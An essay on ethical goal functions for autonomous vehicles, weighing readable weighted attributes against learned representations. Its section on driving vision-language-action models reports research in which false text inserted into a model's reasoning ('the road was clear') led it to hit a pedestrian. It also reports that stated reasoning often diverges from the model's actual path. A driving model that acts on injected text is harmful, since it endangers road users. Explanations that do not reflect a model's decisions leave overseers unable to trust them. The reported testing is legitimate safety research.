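Few people would accept a 40% chance of hitting a cyclist to avoid crossing a painted line. For the vehicle to cross at a risk of 1%, the injury would need a weight of at least −60, a hundred times the weight on crossing. Choices between outcomes that are sure to happen can hardly measure such a ratio. With an injury weight of −6, the logit model predicts that 99.5% of people will choose to cross, and with −60 it predicts that almost everyone will. A sample of 87 people would probably be unanimous either way, yet the vehicle would cross at risks above 10% with the first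 weight and above 1% with the second. For the same reason, the comparisons between severe and mild harms that the Dutch study left out wouldn't have shown how much risk of a severe harm people would accept.

The weight on crossing may also be too large, because it can include respondents' fear of oncoming traffic. A vehicle that calculates the probability of a head-on collision separately would count the same danger twice.

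A fixed rule against severe harm can be too strict, because almost any manoeuvre has some tiny chance of killing somebody. The rule therefore needs a probability below which it doesn't apply, but the survey had no question about where to set it. Participants in the British project by Reed and colleagues broadly agreed that self-driving vehicles should not take risks to save time, which, taken literally, would rule out driving at all.

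A survey can instead make probability one of the attributes. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) describes an experiment by Meder and colleagues in which a car could stay in lane and perhaps hit a pedestrian, or swerve and perhaps hit a bystander. More people chose to swerve as the risk to the pedestrian rose. The researchers also asked for the lowest collision probability at which the car should swerve. Such a threshold gives the missing ratio directly. Someone who would cross the solid line only once the risk of injury reaches 5% treats the injury as 20 times as bad as crossing, if they take the 5% at face value.

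Some participants answered "never swerve", which no finite weight can represent. When the risk to the bystander was unknown, people preferred the car to stay in lane even if it had an 80% chance of hitting the pedestrian. Expected utility has no term for an unknown probability, so a goal function would need an extra attribute for it or a rule for assigning it a value. Very small risks are also hard to picture, so respondents might find it easier to compare injuries per 100,000 similar trips than to compare probabilities of 0.01% and 0.001%.

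The probability of an injury is easily confused with the probability that a person chooses an option. If staying carries a 40% risk of injury, its expected utility is −0.48, and the logit model predicts that 47% of people would cross. A vehicle that chooses the option with the highest expected utility would stay every time at that risk. Copying people's proportions would be worse, because the vehicle would reproduce their disagreements and lapses of attention. It would stay in 35% of cases even if staying were certain to injure the cyclist. But under the highest-utility rule, the decision can change every time the vehicle replans if the estimated risk wavers between 49% and 51%, so engineers would have to add a penalty for changing course.

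### A planner that distributes risk

Some researchers start from risk instead of assuming that outcomes are certain. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) points out that the usual examples, such as a car that must hit either a child or a tunnel entrance, assume that death is almost certain. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) built a working planner around risk, which they define as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause.

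Their planner generates many possible paths. For each path, it uses a neural network's predictions of where other road users will go to calculate the probability of hitting each of them. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the probability of a serious injury, which the researchers estimated from American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. It depends on the point of impact and on the change in a road user's speed:

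speed change of A = [mass of B / (mass of A + mass of B)] × relative speed

If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by 94% of the relative speed and the car's by 6%. The formula uses only quantities that a vehicle can estimate. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately left out age and gender, and they didn't rank death against lifelong disability.

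The planner then discards any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, provided that a safer one exists. It may have to stay behind a cyclist, for example, if overtaking is too dangerous. It gives each remaining path a cost for risk, travel time and comfort, and takes the cheapest. If every path exceeds the limit, only risk counts. The risk cost is a weighted sum of four terms:

- the average risk to everyone involved
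- the average difference in risk between pairs of road users
- the greatest possible harm to anyone, however unlikely
- a deduction for risk to people who are responsible for the danger

For the last term, the planner works out where each road user could legally go and treats a collision outside that area as a sign that the road user broke a rule. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that this method can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger.

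A reader can inspect this formula and find problems with it. Suppose the car's occupants have a risk of 0.001 and a cyclist has a risk of 0.009. The average is 0.005 and the difference is 0.008, which add up to 0.013 if both terms have a weight of one. Now suppose another path raises the occupants' risk to 0.005 and leaves the cyclist's risk unchanged. The average rises to 0.007, but the difference falls to 0.004, so the total drops to 0.011. If the other terms are equal, the planner selects the second path, although it is more dangerous for the occupants and no safer for the cyclist.

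Geisslinger and colleagues ran their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, with equal weights as an example. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that considered only the vehicle's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the ethical planner exposed its own occupants to about the same risk as the selfish one did, and pedestrians and cyclists to much less. But these are the planner's own risk estimates, which it was built to minimise. In the accidents that happened in the simulations, the total harm to other road users was similar for the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers attribute this to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of accidents. They couldn't test the responsibility term, because the simulated traffic didn't react to the vehicle.

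They leave the weights and the maximum risk for society to decide, and plan to ask people for their preferences. A choice experiment could measure these preferences by showing respondents different distributions of risk instead of different injuries. *Maximum acceptable risk as criterion for decision making* (2023) proposes setting the maximum risk by comparison with other kinds of transport.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that the planner estimates risk only from the vehicle's point of view. A driver can't predict what a vehicle in their blind spot will do, even if the vehicle can predict the driver's path well. In 683 simulated scenarios, a planner that considered both points of view accepted 7.5% to 8.7% more risk to the vehicle than one that considered only the vehicle's, and lowered the risk to each of the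 other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The researchers set other people's uncertainty about the vehicle by hand, because models that could estimate it are still at an early stage.

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the same harm formula to train a neural network by trial and error. Their simulation supplied the positions of nearby road users and predicted the movements of pedestrians and cyclists by adding noise to their actual future paths, which a vehicle on the road couldn't know. Training also used fixed rewards of 25 points for arriving and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the same as for leaving the road. The researchers chose these rewards, which are also weights. They are visible in the training objective, but the trained network goes directly from the traffic situation to a target speed and position, so its individual decisions don't show how it weighed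 a cyclist's risk.

### Driving models that give reasons

All three planners receive a list of road users from other software, but many driving systems of 2025 and 2026 have no such list. In an end-to-end system, one network turns camera images into a path, and its intermediate values are unlabeled. Vision-language-action models also generate text about the scene, which might seem to let people read attributes again.

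Nvidia's Alpamayo is a prominent example. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) explains that a language model first generates its reasoning, and a second network then produces a path. The reasoning is typically one sentence, such as an instruction to nudge right because a stopped truck blocks the left side. But as *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains, the second network has access to everything the language model has processed, including the images. The path can therefore depend on information the sentence leaves out.

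*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), by Song, Huai and colleagues, tested whether the reasoning matters by training versions of the same model with different information. The version with images and reasoning scored 92.4 for its driving in simulation, compared with 92.6 without reasoning and 92.5 without reasoning or images. Replacing the stated decision with one from another scene also hardly changed the score. The score fell to 79.2 without the vehicle's speed, past positions and route. However, a test on which a model can score well without images may be too easy to show whether reasoning helps, since continuing as before is often good enough for three seconds.

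In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning of four models and measured how much the path itself changed, compared with blanking the cameras. The newer Alpamayo-1.5 responded most consistently to changes in meaning, but even reversing its stated decision moved the path only 19% as much as blanking the cameras did.

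They also checked whether the unedited reasoning matched the path. When Alpamayo-1.5 said it would go left or right, the path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes. This is a rough test, because a vehicle that nudges around a truck may be back in its lane by the end of the path. Another model, AutoVLA, went the way it said it would in 187 of 202 scenes. But changing the meaning of its reasoning had little effect on the path, so the two may agree because both follow from the same driving instructions.

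*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap between agreement and influence in a simulator. A model called ORION usually changed speed in line with its reasoning. Inserting a text made it slow down, but inserting the same words in shuffled order had almost the same effect, and repeating the word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect. Alpamayo-1.5's driving matched its reasoning less often, but the model did respond to the meaning of inserted text. On an empty road, text about a car ahead made it travel 20 metres less in about six seconds.

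This influence can be dangerous. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted text stating that the road was clear, Alpamayo-1.5 hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials, although it always stopped without the false text. Even with the false text, it stopped for a car blocking the lane. The simulator's images differ from the real streets in its training data, so it probably relied more on the text than it would on a real road.

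Engineers could also question a model directly about a scene. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about which objects affected the vehicle and what would happen if the scene changed. The best model, a general-purpose one, answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9%, perhaps partly because the researchers counted unreadable answers as wrong. Across the models, accuracy had almost no correlation (−0.1) with how closely a model's paths matched real driving.

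A goal function needs the consequences of each possible path, not the model's reasons. Even a perfectly faithful sentence about a stopped truck doesn't give the probability of a collision, the likely injury or the values for other manoeuvres. Alpamayo produces a path by gradually refining random noise, so different noise can give different candidate paths. Separate perception and prediction software could then estimate each candidate's attributes, and the weights could rank the candidates, provided that they include a real alternative such as crossing the line.

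## Whether transparency must give way

Driving models like Alpamayo already choose their paths without a list of attributes. Someone could argue that an ethical goal function should do the same:

1. Real situations differ morally in more ways than a short list of attributes records.
2. Learned representations, such as embeddings and learned terms, capture what the list omits.
3. Nobody can inspect a decision made from learned representations.
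4. Capturing more of what matters is more important than being able to inspect the decision.

If all four premises are true, transparency has to give way.

### What a short list omits

Short lists of attributes leave things out. Only 19% of respondents in the Dutch vehicle study thought its six attributes were enough. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), in its *Report*, likewise wrote that a choice between one human life and another depends on the specific situation. But the Commission concluded that nobody can program such choices in an ethically unquestionable way, not that vehicles need richer representations. Its conclusion also counts against a six-attribute goal function.

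Leaving a fact off the list changes a decision only if the fact differs between the actions and matters enough to reverse their order. In the solid-line example, crossing scores 0.6 higher than staying in lane, so a missing fact has to count against crossing by more than 0.6 to change the decision. The number of missing facts is therefore a poor measure of how often a list leads to a wrong decision.

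There is little evidence that learned representations capture what a table of attributes leaves out. When Sifringer and Alahi added images to the Moral Machine tables, accuracy rose by only 1.3 percentage points. They had made those images from the tables, using the same 20 characters, so the images contained no new information. The small gain therefore doesn't count against learned representations, but the experiment doesn't support them either.

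Their best evidence comes from the version in which the researchers removed men from the table of attributes, where using the images more than restored the lost accuracy. A network can evidently recover a missing attribute, but here anyone who noticed the gap could have added a column. Learned terms also helped predict which real streets people would like to walk along, but that isn't a moral choice. In dilemmas from people's own lives, a model of the raw text did worse than one that used named attributes. To settle the question, researchers would need moral choices about real footage, including kinds of scene that weren't in the model's training data.

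### Weights, values and whole decisions

People who ask for transparency may want to see the weights, which show how much an injury counts compared with a crossed line. They may want to check the attribute values the vehicle recorded, such as "minor injury". Or they may want to follow the whole decision, from the camera image to the turn of the steering wheel.

No current proposal offers the last of these. Even a vehicle with a perfectly readable goal function relies on neural networks to detect cyclists and predict where they will go. The dispute is about the final step, in which the vehicle ranks its possible manoeuvres.

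The step that combines the attributes can stay readable even if a learned model supplies its inputs. In the pipeline by Kwon and colleagues, a language model fills in the attributes and a formula combines them. A reader can see the formula's weights and the attribute values the model recorded, such as "minor injury", but not why the model chose those values.

Opacity does less damage there, because an investigator can often prove that a value is factually wrong. After a crash, for example, hospital records show how bad an injury was, though no such record exists for moral responsibility. The investigator can also work out whether the error changed the decision. If the vehicle estimated a 40% chance of injury and the true figure was 45%, the weights of −1.2 and −0.6 lead to the same decision, because both figures are below the 50% threshold.

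When a network turns the image directly into a utility, an auditor can still test it from outside, for instance with pairs of scenes that differ only in the pedestrian's age. But if the auditor tries 300 random pairs and no decision changes, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that age changes fewer than about 1% of decisions in scenes like those. In a weighted sum with no weight for age, by contrast, age can affect a decision only by affecting the value of another attribute.

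### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Developers could also let a network decide and have a second model explain its decisions afterwards. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that developers should build readable models instead. An explanation that matched the network perfectly could replace it, so any explanation of a true black box must be wrong in some cases, and users can't tell which ones.

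Suppose a network lowers an action's utility by 1 if the person at risk is a blameless child, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Half of the people at risk are children, and half of each age group are blameless. The best explanation that adds separate effects for age and blame gives −0.75 for a blameless child, −0.25 for a child at fault or a blameless adult, and +0.25 for an adult at fault. This explanation accounts for two-thirds of the variation in the network's output, but it is off by 0.25 in every case.

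Even an explanation that predicts a network's output well may use the wrong attributes. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a model that included race, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

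She also criticises saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a network relied on. In one of her examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same. Similarly, a map that highlights a cyclist doesn't show whether the network counted the cyclist's injury or the cyclist's fault.

Rudin thinks people accept these problems because they wrongly believe that readable models must be less accurate. When data consist of meaningful attributes, she argues, simple and complex models usually perform about equally well. In her work on New York's power grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped her team find errors in the data, which improved predictions much more than switching algorithms did. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) questions whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box.

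One reply is that researchers can measure how faithful an explanation is. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, rebuild a model's predictions from its explanation and check how closely the rebuilt predictions match the model's on new data. Across 13 real and 9 synthetic datasets, which kind of explanation scored best depended on how strongly the attributes were related to each other. But their test measures agreement between predictions, and Rudin's point about COMPAS is that such agreement isn't enough.

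A better reply is that a vehicle doesn't receive the street as meaningful attributes. Rudin grants that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision, though she thinks developers can build some interpretability into those models. Her claim about accuracy therefore supports a readable ranking step, but it doesn't show that a readable model could replace the vehicle's perception software. She also accepts using black boxes as a baseline for readable models, as Agrawal and colleagues did with their network.

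Another of her arguments is also a reason against long lists of attributes. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, so if people mistype 1% of them, most forms will contain an error. Similarly, if an extractor gets 1% of values wrong and its errors are independent, it would make at least one error in about 6% of actions with six attributes and 26% of actions with thirty.

### What people need transparency for

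Even if a learned representation captured more than named attributes do, the gain might not justify losing the ability to inspect decisions. Someone injured by a vehicle may want to challenge its decision. With named attributes, they can complain to the manufacturer if the vehicle recorded the wrong injury level, or to whoever approved the weights if injuries count for too little. They can't tell which complaint to make if the vehicle uses a single network.

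For this, the claimant needs the values as well as readable weights. Germany's Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's edition, requires keepers of autonomous vehicles to store data about accidents, near-accidents and unplanned swerves. The required data include speed, position, weather and software version. The list doesn't include the manoeuvres the vehicle rejected or how it scored them.

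Public agreement is another reason for transparency. A parliament can debate whether an injury should count as much as ten crossed lines or a hundred, which it can't do with a network's 86 million weights. The Ethics Commission wanted the guidance for programming vehicles to be public, as transparent as possible, and open to independent review. A defender of networks might answer that the public could instead agree on a procedure, such as training on the choices of a representative sample, just as people accept election results without knowing every voter's reasons. But the public would then be agreeing in advance to whatever the network learned, including any prejudice in the sample.

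Lawmakers may also want to overrule a weight. The German act requires an autonomous vehicle to stop safely and suggest manoeuvres to a human supervisor if it could continue only by breaking traffic law. Engineers can add such a rule to a goal function that has a named attribute for legality. Without that attribute, they would need separate software to detect the violation.

### Leaving age out on purpose

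Sometimes a goal function should ignore something that people care about. The Commission's ninth rule strictly prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. Christoph Lütge, a member of the Commission, said in the Technical University of Munich interview *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* that a car may not choose between a child and an older person on the basis of age because human dignity is inviolable.

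This part of the rule became German law in 2021, as Kirchmair (2023) describes in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*. The Commission had also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but parliament left that out. The law firm CMS writes in *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany* that the law doesn't explicitly prohibit quantitative assessments. A vehicle may therefore be allowed to consider how many people are at risk, but not how old they are.

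Moral Machine players spared the younger group in roughly three dilemmas out of four. A model that includes age will predict such choices better, but a vehicle that acted on those predictions would break German law. Including age therefore makes the goal function worse, even though it captures more of what people care about.

With named attributes, designers can exclude age from the vehicle's calculation by setting its weight to zero. They should still include age in the survey and the estimation, so that other weights don't absorb its effect. But a network that receives the image can recover age from height and gait, just as Sifringer and Alahi's network relearned the characters already listed in the table.

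Age can also re-enter the decision through a named attribute such as harm. The same impact is more likely to kill an 80-year-old than a 30-year-old, so a vehicle that estimates harm for each individual will tend to steer away from the older person. Lawyers may disagree about whether this breaks the rule, but a regulator who can see the harm values can detect the pattern and could require the vehicle to estimate harm for an average adult instead.

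Removing age from the whole system would be dangerous, because a vehicle should recognise children and expect them to run into the road. The prohibition covers only unavoidable accidents. The prediction software therefore needs to know age, but the ranking step must not use it. An auditor can check this separation if the two steps are distinct and exchange named values. If one network turns images into a path, the auditor has no point at which to check what passes from prediction to ranking.

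### When a readable rule is clearly wrong

Readable rules can also cause obvious mistakes. The Commission wanted vehicles to accept damage to property to prevent injury to a person. It acknowledged that the property might be a road tanker that spills its oil, or part of a city's power grid. It kept the rule because current technology can follow it and because the rule should prevent the most harm in most cases.

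Suppose a vehicle swerves into a tanker because its list of attributes omits dangerous cargo, and the crash injures several bystanders. If a learned representation would have recognised the danger, the bystanders could fairly object that they were hurt so that other people could read how the vehicle decides from a table, and it would be little comfort to them that the table showed exactly why it swerved.

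A short list may also look more complete than it is. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether people notice errors in a model's written reasoning. When the reasoning omitted something, people missed the error and still relied heavily on the model in 27.5% of trials, compared with 14.5% for contradictions and 13.0% for invented facts. Rudin points out that if COMPAS were transparent, judges could see that it ignores the seriousness of the current crime, but this experiment suggests that many wouldn't notice.

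But once someone has described the tanker problem, designers can add an attribute for dangerous cargo. Omissions would justify giving up transparency only if they cause serious harm and people can't put them into words even after seeing the results. The accuracy figures don't show how common such omissions are, because they measure how well a model predicts people's choices, not how much harm a vehicle would prevent.

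### Whether readable models help people catch errors

If readers trust whatever they can read, transparency may hide mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, most of whom estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone with a model saw the same predictions, but only some could see the model's weights. The model used either two or eight attributes.

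People who saw the weights of the two-attribute model were best at guessing what it would predict, but they were no more likely to follow its predictions when doing so would have helped them. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

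This probably happened because the weights distracted them from the strange layout. A note about the layout almost eliminated the difference between the groups. People also corrected the mistake better if they had made their own estimates before seeing the model. Those who saw all eight weights were worst at predicting both the model's output and the prices, so publishing thirty weights may not help people predict either.

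Other experiments also found little benefit. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people predicted demand for bicycles with a mean error of 108.75 if they could see how the model worked and 115.90 if they couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations didn't help the clinicians recognise the bias.

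*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) describes an experiment with a model that predicted every Black male law graduate would fail the bar exam and every other graduate would pass. The 83 participants saw different amounts of accurate but unhelpful information, such as the model's overall accuracy and charts of the candidate's grades. Those who saw all of it agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. They also noticed problems with race or gender less often than the group that saw the least.

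The participants in that study never saw the model's rule, which fits in one sentence and would presumably have alarmed most of them. The experiment is therefore a reason to be wary of explanations that surround a model with irrelevant facts, but it doesn't show that readable weights mislead people.

These studies mostly tested people who judged one case at a time, whereas an auditor can spend weeks running a goal function on thousands of scenes. The clearest benefit Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found was that people could predict what a model would do, which is also what an auditor most needs. Their other results suggest that auditors should judge each scene before they see the model's score, and that software should flag unusual combinations of attributes.

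### What each design lets an auditor check

Between a hand-filled table and a single network there are several compromises, and they differ in what an auditor can verify.

| Design | How much each attribute counts | Whether the attribute values are right | Whether age has an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, values entered by people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weighted sum, values from an extractor | Yes | Yes, on scenes with trusted values | By testing whether the values change with age |
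| Concept bottleneck trained on choices | Only if the scores don't leak | Yes, on labelled scenes | By testing, and more easily if scores are rounded to yes or no |
| Network that sets the weights on named attributes | One scene at a time | As for a weighted sum | Yes, if the network's inputs can't reveal age |
| Named attributes plus a learned term | Only part of each attribute's effect | For the named attributes only | Only by outside tests |
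| Learned attributes that people have named | Only if the names fit | By comparing them with people's judgments | Only by outside tests |
| Embedding or single network | No | No named values to check | Only by outside tests |

An extractor with a weighted sum gives up the least transparency, since the auditor can still read every weight and measure the errors in the extracted values. But it can't respond to anything outside its list, and that ability is the main reason to use a learned term.

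Designers could limit the learned term instead of removing it. If it can only range from −0.2 to 0.2 for each action, it can change the difference between two actions by at most 0.4. It couldn't reverse the lead of 0.6 in the solid-line example, and the vehicle could record every decision that the term did reverse. But when harm and everything else on the list are equal for two people, the named attributes produce a tie, and even a tiny learned term determines who gets hurt. It might do so by age, in the situation that the German rule covers. A vehicle in Germany would have to switch the term off whenever lives are unavoidably at risk.

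Researchers could also keep the network out of the vehicle and use it only to test the readable model, as Agrawal and colleagues did. Where the two disagree, they would ask people what the list is missing. They could then add dangerous cargo as an attribute with its own weight. This takes longer than using the network to make decisions, and a vehicle might hit a tanker before the attribute is added.
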